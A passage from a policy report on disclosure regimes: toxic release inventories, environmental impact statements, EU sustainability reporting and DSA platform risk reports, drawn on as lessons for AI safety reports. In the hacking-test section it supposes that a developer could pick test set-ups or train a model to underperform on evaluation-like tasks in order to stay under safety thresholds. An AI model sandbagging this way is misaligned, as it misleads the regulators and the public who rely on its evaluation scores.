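so about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. This pattern is known as Benford's law, and people who make up numbers tend not to reproduce it. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not follow the expected pattern, and de Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not estimating their emissions of these two heavily regulated chemicals accurately. The test can't distinguish a plant that lied from one that guessed.

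A company can also make its figures look better without reporting anything false. Whether a facility has to report a chemical depends on how much it makes or uses, but the public figures show how much it releases. A factory that reduces its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,900 no longer has to report the chemical, and its recorded releases fall to zero even if it still releases almost as much.

In *What do we really know?*, Bennear (2008) estimated the size of this effect with data from Massachusetts, where facilities must also report how much of each chemical they use. The state's form has an optional question about why a facility stopped reporting a chemical. About a third answered, and Bennear used their answers to predict the reasons of the rest.

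Stavins and Miller illustrate the method with a factory that released 500 pounds of each of two chemicals in 1992. In 1993 it reported 495 pounds of the first, and its use of the second fell below the threshold.

| Assumption about the second chemical | Total for 1993 | Change from 1,000 pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Releases stopped, as the public data imply | 495 pounds | −50.5% |
| Releases fell by 5%, the average for all facilities | 970 pounds | −3% |
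| Releases stayed the same | 995 pounds | −0.5% |

Bennear found that up to 40% of the recorded decline in Massachusetts may have come from chemicals that dropped below the threshold. When facilities were ranked in four groups from cleanest to dirtiest, up to 45% of the rankings may have been wrong. Both figures are worst cases, since they assume facilities kept releasing a chemical at the last reported level indefinitely.

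SB 53 has the same weakness, because its reports are supposed to be about danger but its threshold measures the computing used to train a model. A developer that uses 0.9 × 10^26 operations, just under the threshold, does not have to publish a transparency report, even if better methods make its model as capable as a rival's above the threshold. If many developers did this, the public record would show fewer frontier models without any reduction in danger.

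Pounds are also a crude measure of harm, because one chemical can be far more toxic than another and a release matters more in a city than in a desert. The EPA has tools that combine quantities with toxicity and exposure, but it can drop this analysis and still publish the raw figures. In a separate national dataset on air pollution, the agency had published estimates of cancer risk for more than two decades. Mulkey (2026), in *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark*, reports that the latest update left them out. The Union of Concerned Scientists had used such estimates to map 23 sterilisation plants whose emissions raised the risk of cancer nearby. Residents can still look up the pollution data, but they now have to estimate the risk themselves.

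### A statement that must come before the decision

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in 1970, applies to projects that the federal government builds, funds or approves. If a project could significantly affect the environment, the agency in charge must write an impact statement that describes the effects and considers alternatives. The agency announces that it is starting, publishes a draft, takes public comments, and publishes a final version. It must then normally wait at least 30 days before deciding. About 99% of reviews under the Act take a shorter route, so full statements are mostly for the largest or most disputed projects.

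The environmental impact statement solves the inventory's timing problem because the information exists before construction begins. It doesn't solve the comparison problem, since a statement on a railway and one on a forest plan have many of the same headings but no figures that a reader could usefully compare.

Opponents of a project can challenge the statement in court. Judges can't reject a project under NEPA just because it is harmful, but they can find that the agency failed to study something and send the statement back, often cancelling the approval in the meantime. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a pro-business legal group, complains that the Act barely specifies what a statement must contain, so judges set the requirements case by case as they ruled on what agencies had left out. An agency might lose because its data were too old or because it had overlooked one more alternative.

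This gives agencies a strong reason to add pages. Suppose an agency thinks that leaving out a minor topic would raise its chance of losing in court by five percentage points, and that losing would delay the project by two years. The omission adds about five weeks of expected delay (5% of 104 weeks). If staff can write the missing section in two weeks, they should write it, even if they think nobody will read it.

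The threat of a lawsuit is real. Among 355 major transport and energy projects that completed a federal study between 2010 and 2018, 28% of those that needed a full impact statement faced lawsuits, as did nearly two-thirds of the solar projects. R Street Institute (2021), a think tank, also reports that agencies that took longer over their documents tended to win more often. This is only a correlation, since agencies handle different kinds of projects, but it would encourage any government lawyer who wanted to add material to a statement.

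### Long statements and attempts to shorten them

In *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020), the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, measured 656 statements. The median final statement was 447 pages and the average was 661, plus appendices averaging another 1,042 pages. The rules at the time said that the main text should normally be under 150 pages, or under 300 for unusually complex projects. Only 7% of the documents had 150 pages or fewer, and 27% had 300 or fewer, but those counts include summaries and lists that the limit did not cover. When the Council excluded those sections from the 2018 statements, 51% met the 300-page limit.

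The Council lists possible lawsuits as one influence on the length of statements but did not measure their effect. Statements grew by an average of 86 pages between draft and final version, mostly because agencies added the public's comments and their own replies. Someone who wrote in about a well or a school may value those pages most.

In 2023 Congress wrote the page limits into the Act, at 150 pages or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects, and gave agencies two years to finish a statement. The page limits don't count appendices, so an agency can comply by moving text into them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), an agency could also extend the deadline in writing for as long as it needed to finish the statement.

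The median time to complete an environmental impact statement, from first notice to final statement, fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 in 2024, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). But it had already reached 2.5 years in 2021, two years before the new deadline, and the Council says it is too early to measure the deadline's effect. In *Comments on the Council on Environmental Quality NPRM* (2020), law professors objected to an earlier proposal because they thought arbitrary limits on time and length would undermine the reviews.

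The Supreme Court went further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal Surface Transportation Board had written a 3,600-page impact statement. An appeals court found it inadequate because the Board had not fully studied the effects of drilling more oil at one end of the railway and refining it at the other.

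The justices reversed that decision 8–0. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, they held that the lower court should have deferred substantially to the Board, which did not have to consider projects separate in time or place from the railway. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, urged agencies to stop producing such long statements. Marotta, in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, expects more projects to go ahead even when a court finds an error. Critics see the ruling as part of a broader retreat, and *Repealing Environmental Law’s Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law* places it among several recent defeats for environmental law at the Court.

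The ruling makes it possible to test the defensive explanation. If agencies wrote long statements mainly because they feared judges, the statements they began after May 2025 should be shorter. At the 2024 pace, an agency that began a typical statement in May 2025 would finish it in mid-2027.

### Whether writing the statement changes the project

An unread statement could still be worthwhile if writing it improved the project. In the railway case, the Board ordered 91 measures to reduce the harm, such as dampening noise and protecting wildlife, according to a defender of the Board quoted in *Supreme Court Curbs Scope of Environmental Reviews* (2025). The Board might have ordered some of these without a statement. Agencies may also abandon a bad option before they publish anything, and those cases leave little evidence.

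A related kind of law provides firmer evidence. During the 1990s, fourteen states made factories write plans for preventing pollution and file public reports on their progress. A study of about 31,000 plants, which Stavins and Miller summarise, found that plants under these laws cut their toxic releases by 30% more than other plants. So requiring an organisation to study a problem can change what it does, at least when it has to report the results afterwards. However, the study's release figures came from the inventory, so some of the improvement could be the kind that Bennear found.

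People also disagree about how much environmental review delays projects. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, argues that it is rarely the main cause of delay.

California's transparency reports resemble impact statements in their timing, but no official has to read one before launch, and the public can't sue for penalties over an omission. SB 53 therefore creates little of the pressure that made impact statements longer, so something else must explain the 319-page card for Fable 5. If a future law required approval before release and let competitors or campaigners challenge the report in court, developers would have the same reason as the Surface Transportation Board to cover every topic. They would also have to do the work while they could still change the model.

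### Looking for the equivalent of a pound

A pound of lead is the same amount at every factory and in every year, so readers can add one factory's pounds to another's. AI safety has no equivalent quantity, though several measures come close.

Training compute is the easiest quantity to count, and Californian and European law already use it. But it measures the size of the training effort, and two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in capability and in how well their developers have protected them. The same amount of compute also produces a more capable model each year as methods improve.

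A count of serious incidents comes closer to measuring harm. Widely used models will have more incidents, so readers would need a rate, such as incidents per million conversations. Even then, a developer that never looked for misuse would report the lowest rate and appear the safest. Factories have a similar incentive not to measure, but the EPA's air monitors provide some independent check on them.

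Another option is the number of hours testers need to get past a model's safeguards, but this number, like OpenAI's jailbreak counts, depends heavily on the testers' skill.

Scores on dangerous-capability tests are probably the best candidate, because they measure what the model can do. They also look like a shared unit, since two companies can run the same test and each report a percentage.

### One hacking test and two models

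Suppose a regulator orders every developer to report a score on the same test of 200 hacking tasks. Harrow Labs has a model called Alder, and its rival Pike Systems has one called Birch. The table shows what each model would score under each of three set-ups.

| Set-up | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions, no tools | 40 tasks (20%) | 52 tasks (26%) |
| Instructions to plan first and check the result | 56 tasks (28%) | 60 tasks (30%) |
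| The same instructions, plus a computer for running code | 90 tasks (45%) | 76 tasks (38%) |

If Harrow uses the second set-up and Pike the third, both companies will have reported truthfully, but the public will see 28% for Alder and 38% for Birch. They will conclude that Birch is the more dangerous model, even though Alder is more dangerous when both models have the same tools.

The regulator could choose one set-up for everyone, but that choice would decide the ranking, because Birch comes out ahead without tools and Alder comes out ahead with them. With lead, any accurate scales would give the same ranking. The third row is the best guide to danger here because a real attacker would give the model a computer. But attackers keep finding better tools, so a set-up that was realistic in January might understate the danger by June.

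The number of attempts matters just as much. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts per task would raise its expected score to

1 − (1 − 0.10)¹⁰ = 65%

The 65% figure roughly applies to an attacker who can retry without consequence, and the 10% figure applies to one who would be caught after a single failure.

The test will also change. Suppose a year later its makers find that the answers to 50 tasks have leaked onto the internet, and remove those tasks. Alder had solved 40 of them with tools, so it would have solved 50 of the remaining 150, or 33%. Harrow's next model, Cedar, solves 45% of the new version. Anyone comparing the two reports would see 45% in both years and assume nothing had changed, although the score on the same 150 tasks had risen from 33% to 45%.

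A threshold would make these choices more tempting. If Harrow's framework required extra safeguards at 40%, Harrow could avoid them by testing Alder without a computer, much as a factory avoids a report by using slightly less of a chemical. The EU code makes this harder by requiring developers to describe how they brought out a model's full ability, but SB 53 has no such rule. A developer could also train a model to do badly on tasks that resemble the test. Outsiders can check a factory's emissions with an air monitor, but to check a developer's results they would need to test the model themselves.

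The toxics inventory moved share prices even though pounds are a flawed unit. That is a fair reason to publish test scores now, with the test set-up beside them, rather than wait for a perfect unit. But pounds reliably measure quantity when a factory reports honestly, whereas even an honestly reported score can mislead readers about the ability it is supposed to measure.

Comparisons within one company are more promising. Harrow could run Alder and Cedar on the same tasks with the same tools and publish both scores, so readers could see how much better the new model is at hacking. Harrow would have to keep Alder available for retesting after it stopped selling the model.

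## Climate and sustainability reports

Companies can report greenhouse gases in tonnes, a unit as convenient as the pounds used in the toxics inventory, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the climate equally wherever a company emits it. Even so, climate reporting began mostly as voluntary prose. The EU then made climate reporting mandatory, as lawmakers are now doing with AI safety reports, but it has withdrawn much of that requirement since 2025.

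### The TCFD's voluntary outline

The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). In 2017 the task force published an outline for reports on how climate change could affect a company's finances. The outline has eleven items in four groups: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. A company that follows it explains, for example, how its board oversees climate risks, how its business would cope with different amounts of warming, and how much greenhouse gas it emits.

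Companies could declare support for the outline and then decide how to fill it in. SB 53 gives AI developers similar freedom, because it lists what they must summarise but not which tests they must run.

*Cheap talk and cherry-picking* (Bingler, Kraus and Leippold, 2021) examined whether the TCFD's supporters disclosed what mattered. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, on thousands of sentences about climate risk that matched the TCFD's recommendations. They then used it to analyse the supporters' disclosures, and concluded that the support was "mostly cheap talk". In a summary for investors, they explain that companies often rearranged existing information to fit the TCFD's outline and favoured the categories that required the least material disclosures. For instance, a company can name the committee that discusses climate change without revealing how much money the company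 could lose.

Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) later analysed companies' promises in *Cheap Talk in Corporate Climate Commitments*, using 14,584 annual reports for 2010 to 2020 from companies in the MSCI World share index. They measured cheap talk by comparing precise commitments, such as "We will cut our factories' emissions by 40% by 2030", with imprecise ones, such as "we aim to reduce our footprint".

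Bingler and colleagues found less cheap talk only at companies that faced targeted engagement, in which investors press a particular company about its climate plans. This is a correlation, and investors may pick companies that are already willing to improve. But it fits the evidence on the SEC's comment letters, which led companies to write more about their own circumstances.

### Carbon figures in British annual reports

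In 2013 Britain began requiring listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared these companies with a control group of other European companies, using difference-in-differences. If, for example, emissions fell by 12% at the British companies and by 4% at the others, the estimated effect of the rule would be a reduction of eight percentage points.

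Those two figures are invented, but the study's actual estimate was also a reduction of about 8%. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the rule, so anything else that affected only British companies at the time could distort the result.

The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier draft by Downar and colleagues put it at 14% to 18%, and Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated about 16% for the same law. All three estimates show that emissions fell. Jouvenot and Krueger found that companies cut emissions by making costly changes to their operations. In the Downar draft, production costs rose by an average of 9%, but sales rose almost enough to offset the increase.

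The British duty was narrow. It required companies to report a figure in tonnes, which they can't easily replace with boilerplate. The duty is some of the best evidence that mandatory reporting can change what companies do as well as what they write.

### When a mandate produces generic text

Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2019), in *Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting*, reviewed research on what would happen if American companies had to report on sustainability. They expected a mandate to make boilerplate more common, because a company that would lose by reporting frankly can use generic text to comply with the letter of the rules. They cited a review that found widespread boilerplate in statements under Britain's Modern Slavery Act.

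Standards can limit vague reporting by prescribing in detail what companies must report and how, but detailed standards suit fewer companies. A question about hazardous waste is useful for a chemical manufacturer and nearly pointless for a bank. A standard-setter who wants one set of rules for every industry therefore has to leave companies some discretion, which they can use to be vague.

Some disclosure rules also require information that companies don't have. An American law required companies to report whether their products contained minerals that financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of Congo. Of more than 1,300 companies, 80% could not tell, and only 1% could say with certainty that their products were free of such minerals. An AI developer required to state the probability that its model would cause a catastrophe might be similarly unable to answer.

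Christensen and colleagues also argue that disclosure reduces harm to outsiders only if certain conditions hold. The standards must be specific and properly enforced, the worst performers must not already disclose their records voluntarily, and the people who could pressure a company must understand the information. They doubt that consumers can judge which pollutants matter most. For complex dangers, they cite airline safety, which the American government regulates directly instead of publishing safety data and letting passengers choose.

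### The EU directive and its test of materiality

The EU chose detailed standards. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), adopted in 2022, replaced a looser directive and introduced the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS). These cover ten topics, including climate change, pollution, a company's own workforce and business conduct. *SARA* (2026), a paper on software for auditing the reports, counts roughly 1,700 requirements. An outside firm must check each report.

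No company has to meet all 1,700 requirements, because the standards let companies leave out what is not material. In American securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the total mix of available information. The EU uses a broader test called double materiality, under which a company must also report its significant effects on people and the environment. Suppose a bottling plant draws water from a dry valley. Its water use is financially material if a shortage could stop production. Under the EU test, it can also be material because nearby farms are losing their water, even if the company loses no money.

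Without a materiality test, a software company might have to report on microplastics. But each company applies the test itself, typically by scoring each issue for severity and likelihood and leaving out those below a threshold it has also chosen. If two bottlers both score their water use at 2.8 out of 5, one with a threshold of 2.5 will publish its water figures, while one with a threshold of 3 can leave them out. Readers of the second report might assume that the company uses little water.

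ESMA's *Materiality matters (!)* (2025), a review by the EU's securities markets regulator, examined how 91 companies from 23 countries had applied the test in their first reports. Almost 20% gave no information about their thresholds. More than 27% omitted the required explanation of how they had judged topics immaterial, so readers could not tell whether those companies had good reasons for leaving those topics out.

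Companies also scored impacts at different stages. The standards require them to assess an impact before counting any measures they take to reduce it. About 72% clearly did so, but the rest either didn't make their approach clear or assessed the impact that remained after those measures. The same problem makes OpenAI's "High" hard to compare with Meta's "acceptable".

AI rules, too, let developers leave some dangers unreported. Under SB 53, developers can omit dangers that fall outside the law's narrow definition of catastrophic risk, and they can also leave a danger out of their own frameworks. If a developer explained why it excluded a danger, readers could at least dispute the decision.

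### The first two years of reports

ESMA found that about 60% of the companies met the overall aim of explaining how they had decided what was material. Some of the others used boilerplate from official guidance. They repeated the steps of a method for scoring impacts suggested by EFRAG, the association that drafts the standards for the European Commission, without saying how they had applied them. One better report defined "low" on its scale as a problem that occurred at one site and "very high" as one that occurred at all of them. ESMA's sample was small and unrepresentative, and companies that reported early in the year were over-represented.

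*First CSRD disclosures*, by analysts at the bank ING, also reports that differences in style greatly impeded comparison, and that the companies that published materiality scores used scales and thresholds too different to compare.

*Uncovering the Red Tape* (2025), a study of 1,000 companies by the accounting firm BDO, found that sustainability statements under the new standards averaged 110 pages, compared with 27 for other sustainability statements. Outside firms had checked 93% of the statements under the new standards and 58% of the others.

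National regulators examined a sample of the first reports, chosen based on risk rather than at random. They required 15 companies to make corrections in future statements, and another 19 examinations were still open, according to Hogan Lovells' *ESMA publishes 2025 report on EU corporate reporting enforcement and regulatory activities*. BDO's *ESMA publishes report on 2025 Corporate reporting enforcement and regulatory activities* summarises the overall verdict on first-year reporting as "generally satisfactory", with frequent weaknesses in materiality assessments and climate disclosures.

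EFRAG's *State of Play 2026* (2026) covers 905 statements for 2025, the second year of reporting. The share of companies with a plan for reducing their contribution to climate change rose from 55% the year before to 69%. Some of that rise may come from a change in the sample, since only 554 companies were in both years' studies and the share of companies from Sweden and Norway grew.

On average, companies judged 6.4 of the ten topics material but set measurable targets for only 3.3. More than two-thirds gave figures on pollution, water and similar topics only for the whole company, which is of little use to someone who lives near one factory.

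The standards worked best where they required a defined number. EFRAG could calculate that women earned on average 14.3% less than men across the companies, which would not have been possible from 905 statements of commitment to equal pay. The figure still needs context, because the gap may reflect differences in the jobs men and women do or in what they are paid for the same job. Only 12% of companies added a figure adjusted for differences in jobs.

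### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

In September 2024 a report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, strengthened calls to cut reporting duties. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed the Omnibus, a simplification package that would shrink the reporting system. The Commission made this proposal before it could have seen all of the first reports, some of which BDO still could not find two months later.

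A "stop the clock" directive in April 2025 gave two more years to companies that had not yet begun reporting. The full changes became law in February 2026. Two law firm summaries, Eubelius' *Omnibus I package* and DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*, describe the main changes. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026) revised the reporting standards.

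| | Original rules | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Listed companies, and those that meet two of three tests: 250 employees, €50 million turnover, €25 million in assets | Those with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million turnover |
| Mandatory data points | Full set | Over 60% fewer |
| Separate standards for each industry | Planned | Dropped |
| Immaterial information | Companies may omit it | Companies "shall not" report it, with some exceptions |
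| Outside check | Limited, with a stricter one possible later | Limited only |

Estimates cited by the consultancy Greenstep suggest that about 80% of the companies originally covered no longer have to report. They can use a simpler voluntary standard instead.

The revised standards took effect on 10 November 2026 and apply to financial years from 2027, according to XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law*, so the first compulsory reports under them will appear in 2028. For 2026, a company may use the old standards, the new ones, or the old ones with some of the new exemptions. It must state which it chose, but anyone comparing companies for that year will have to reconcile three kinds of report. The rules for outside checks of the reports are unfinished, and the Commission is consulting on them until January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Corporate sustainability reports face scrutiny as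 EU drafts oversight standards* (2026).

### Cost and comparability

Supporters of the cuts see the original rules as expensive box-ticking. EFRAG estimated that its draft of the revised standards would save companies €3.7 billion between 2027 and 2031, or 34% of their reporting costs. Removing 61% of the mandatory data points would therefore save only about a third of the cost. The deleted data points may have been cheaper than average to report, or much of the cost may come from systems and audits that a company needs however many data points it reports.

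Defenders of the original rules reply that the EU abandoned comparability just as the data began to arrive. Kerstin Lopatta, who chairs EFRAG's sustainability reporting board, takes no position on the cuts but writes that the EU made reporting mandatory on the argument that "transparency must be required to be reliable". The accounting firm BDO credits the standards with making disclosures more comparable. Neither is neutral, since EFRAG drafted the standards and accounting firms earn fees for checking reports. But the critics' figures are incomplete, because EFRAG estimated the savings in euros and assessed the loss of information mainly in words.

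The defenders' complaint about the number of companies is weaker than it first appears. In ESMA's sample, 90% of the companies already had more than 1,000 employees. Many of the businesses that dropped out had never filed a report, so they had no data series to interrupt, though they now won't start one.

The complaint is stronger when it comes to the new choices companies have. They may now omit information if disclosing it would seriously harm their commercial position. They may also choose between two definitions of which emissions are theirs, a change that brings the EU closer to global standards. Suppose two energy companies share a refinery that emits a million tonnes a year. The first controls it financially and the second runs it. If the first counts only sites it runs and the second counts only sites it controls financially, neither will include the million tonnes in its direct emissions.

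The Commission told EFRAG to prioritize numbers over narrative text, and numbers are harder to write as boilerplate. EFRAG is also preparing digital labels that would let software collect the same figure from every company. Shorter reports with well-defined numbers could be easier to compare than 110-page ones, as long as companies can't choose the definitions.

### How much detail to require

The TCFD's eleven open-ended items produced a lot of generic prose. The EU's 1,700 requirements produced better data, but their cost helped critics get most of the mandatory ones repealed within two years of the first reports. Britain's requirement to report emissions figures seems to have done more good for its size than either. A sensible rule for AI would probably require a few precisely defined results and leave the rest of the report to the developer.

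Language models make it riskier to rely on prose. *ESGPT* (2026) compares models that write a TCFD-style report by using a company's existing documents to answer eleven questions. Working from a 2016 report by the oil company Petrobras, one model wrote that the company disclosed all three standard categories of emissions, but also, in the same answer, that the company gave no explicit data for the third. Software can also help readers, though it can't extract results that a company never published. EFRAG used a language model, with manual checks, to answer 18 questions about each of the 905 statements.

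The European experience is a poor guide to what AI developers can afford. If a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue paid 20 people $300,000 each to write its reports, it would spend $6 million a year, or 0.03% of its revenue. A team of 20 would be 8% of the workforce at a European manufacturer with 250 employees. The EU AI code's drafters expected only 5 to 15 companies to have to comply, so the total cost would be small even if each report were very detailed.

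Detailed questions should also suit AI developers better. Europe's standards had to work for banks, cement makers and supermarkets, whereas frontier developers all make general-purpose models and worry about many of the same dangers. For example, the question of how much a model helps a novice build a biological weapon applies to all of them.

Mandatory AI safety reports could face weaker or stronger political opposition than sustainability reports did. The few very rich companies that would have to write them can't credibly complain about paperwork, as thousands of medium-sized companies could. But each large AI developer has more influence than a typical manufacturer, and can make the same argument about competitiveness that Draghi's report made for European industry.

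Detailed standards are harder to maintain for AI, however, because tests go out of date so quickly. The EU took 17 months to go from proposing changes to its sustainability standards to revising them, and companies don't have to use the revised standards until the 2027 financial year. A list of AI tests that took as long to revise would be out of date for most of the time it was in use.

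## Platform risk reports under the EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, is the closest precedent for the Model Report because the same regulator reads reports from some of the same companies. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which develop frontier models, already send the European Commission yearly reports under the DSA on the systemic risks of YouTube, Facebook and LinkedIn.

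The AI Act and the DSA mean different things by systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that the AI Act defines the term, whereas the DSA only lists examples. These include illegal content, damage to elections and fundamental rights, and harm to children. The DSA's reporting duty applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU.

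### Assessment, audit and publication

Each year a company must assess how the design and use of its service contribute to these risks and then take measures to reduce them. The company chooses and pays an independent auditor, who checks at least once a year whether it has complied with the DSA. If the auditor's opinion is not positive, the company must write another report on how it will respond.

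Companies send the risk assessment to the Commission as soon as it is finished. They must publish it, together with the audit report, within three months of receiving the audit report. They may remove confidential information and anything that would expose security weaknesses from the published versions, but the Commission receives the full text.

The public waited more than a year for the first reports. Nineteen services had finished their assessments by the end of summer 2023, according to Tech Policy Press' *What to Do with the Long-Awaited DSA Systemic Risk Assessments*. DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports* (2024) records that 19 of the 25 services then covered published the first reports between 22 November and 4 December 2024. In the meantime, the Commission refused a request for one social media platform's 2023 assessment. The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates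 complaints about EU institutions, found that the Commission's handling of the request was maladministration.

Later reports came out faster. The one X published in late 2025 has figures up to June of that year.

### What readers found in the risk assessments

When the first reports appeared, the Commission called them a step towards "a new era of transparency and accountability", according to Agence Europe's *Major online platforms publish their first DSA assessment reports* (2024). Lawfare noted that they ran to thousands of pages and that few people outside expert circles read them. Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) also called them an important step forward. But the institute thought most of them paid too little attention to platform design and were not specific about data, metrics and methods.

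The reports were hard to compare because the Commission had not prescribed a method. Apart from Meta's two services, every platform that *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) reviewed reported risk in its own way.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil-society group, followed Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube through three rounds of reports. Its *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026) concludes that the later reports were better organised and easier to read, but that their content had not meaningfully improved. Most of the first reports had no section on fundamental rights, for example, while by the third round every platform except YouTube had one. But in its section, TikTok rates the remaining risk to fundamental rights as "Medium" without explaining how severe or likely the harm is, or which rights are most at risk. X sorts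 its risks into three tiers but doesn't publish the criteria.

ECNL complains mostly about evidence that companies left out, and much less about redactions. SB 53 has the same gap, because it requires developers to justify redactions but not omissions.

ECNL also quotes passages from the Facebook and Instagram reports that list the same six ways content moderation can go wrong, in almost the same words. Some repetition is reasonable, because Meta uses the same rules and staff to moderate both services. But Liberties and EPD, two groups that campaign on civil liberties and democracy, object in *From First to Second Iteration* (2026) that the near-identical reports do not meaningfully address Instagram's political influencers or its many young users.

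Liberties and EPD compared the reports of late 2025 with those of a year earlier, looking only at elections and public debate. They rated each company on four benchmarks, from "very weak" to "very strong". Meta, Google and LinkedIn never scored above "limited", the middle rating, and Meta was rated "very weak" on how well an outsider could judge whether its safeguards worked. The platforms listed many safeguards but gave no baseline figures to measure them against. The ratings partly reflect the groups' view that harm comes from platforms' design as much as from people who misuse them. A company that disagreed with this view could write a very specific report and still score badly.

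Regulators were slow to explain what they wanted. The Commission and national authorities published a joint report on the first round, but according to Liberties and EPD, they expressly avoided giving guidance or judging compliance in it.

The reports changed where the Commission gave guidance. It published guidelines on protecting children in July 2025, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their practices with them. Snapchat added two risks to its report, children under 13 getting onto the platform and criminals recruiting minors. Meta's statement that it had "fully integrated" the guidelines is much less informative.

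Platforms also described generative AI as an emerging threat in their 2025 reports and covered it routinely in their 2026 ones. Google added the risk that users form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X acknowledged that AI makes "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but treated this mostly as a problem with images made elsewhere. The EU is investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, generated sexual images of people without their consent.

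### Common templates for content-moderation reports

Very large platforms must also publish a report every six months on the posts and accounts they restrict. These reports consist mostly of numbers, which companies at first defined differently. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Digital Services Act Truly a Transparency Machine?* found that TikTok counted a removal as accurate unless it reinstated the post after an appeal, whereas Google measured accuracy by checking a sample of its decisions.

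*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) imposed common templates. All very large platforms now report on the same six-month periods, publish within two months of the end of each period, and use machine-readable files. The templates limit each written answer to 5,000 characters. Companies must label corrected versions and keep every version public for at least five years.

The first reports in this format covered July to December 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the totals in eight platforms' reports with an EU database to which platforms must send a record of each moderation decision, using all 630 million records for the period. The common format made it possible to do this largely with software.

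Under the template, platforms report three measures of automated moderation. Accuracy is the share of the software's decisions that are right, precision is the share of removed posts that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software removed.

| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Own-initiative actions in report | Same actions in database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
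| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 172 million | 184 million |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | 20 million | 0.7 million |
| TikTok | 92% | 98% | 94% | 259 million | 169 million |
| X | 99% | 99.8% | 99% | 21 million | None |
| YouTube, users' content | 99% | 86% | 0.15% | 30 million | 0.2 million |
| YouTube, advertisements | 98% | 96% | 99.96% | 48 million | 49 million |

Facebook's figures can all be true, even though they look contradictory. Suppose 100 of a million posts break the rules, and the software removes 52 of them along with two harmless posts. Its precision is 96% and its recall is 52%. Its accuracy is 99.995%, because it left almost all the harmless posts alone. The template requires all three figures, which matters because a company that could publish only one would choose accuracy.

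The last two columns should match, because both count actions that platforms took on their own initiative against violations of their terms. They nearly match for Facebook and YouTube's advertisements, but for users' content on YouTube, the report has about 180 times as many actions as the database. Trujillo and colleagues can't tell which source is right. The companies may have made errors or counted different things.

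Some mistakes were simpler. Companies had to break down the three measures by all 24 official EU languages, but TikTok and YouTube broke them down by country, and X covered only seven languages. X also reported more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total. Instead of entering user numbers in the template, YouTube linked to a PDF that listed 47 million users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million people. Google blamed the lack of precise guidance on how to count users.

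The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents the first round favourably. Trujillo and colleagues found problems at all eight platforms. They recommend clearer definitions, and software that checks each file before publication. Such software would catch mistakes like wrong language codes, but it would not have caught YouTube's recall of 0.15%, because that is a valid number in the right place.

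### Why an accuracy figure can be hard to test

TikTok reported accuracy of over 98% for the first half of 2025. ECNL pointed out that users appealed more than 3 million decisions in the same period and TikTok reinstated about 1.3 million items, or 43%. That share is likely to be higher than the error rate across all decisions, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a good case. If TikTok made about as many decisions in that period as it reported for the next six months, the 1.3 million reinstatements would be 0.5% of them.

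Users appealed about 2% of the labels X put on posts to restrict their reach, and X reversed 1% of the labels they appealed. ECNL reports that X took this to mean the labels were about 99% accurate. That was a mistake, because the reversal rate doesn't measure the accuracy of the other 98% of labels, which nobody had appealed.

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) suggests a better use of appeals. When a platform reverses a removal on appeal, it admits the removal was wrong, so the number of successful appeals is a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. Suppose a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong, then removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. At least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, so the platform has broken its promise.

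Some reversals may not be real admissions of error, perhaps because the user supplied new evidence. The general test is therefore

(1 − ε) × R ÷ D > b

where D is the number of removals, R the number reversed, b the promised maximum error rate, and ε the share of reversals that were not real admissions. In the example, the platform has missed its target unless ε is at least 36%. It doesn't matter that people who appeal are unusual, because any errors nobody appealed against would only raise the total. But the test can't show that a platform met its target, since few reversals may just mean few appeals.

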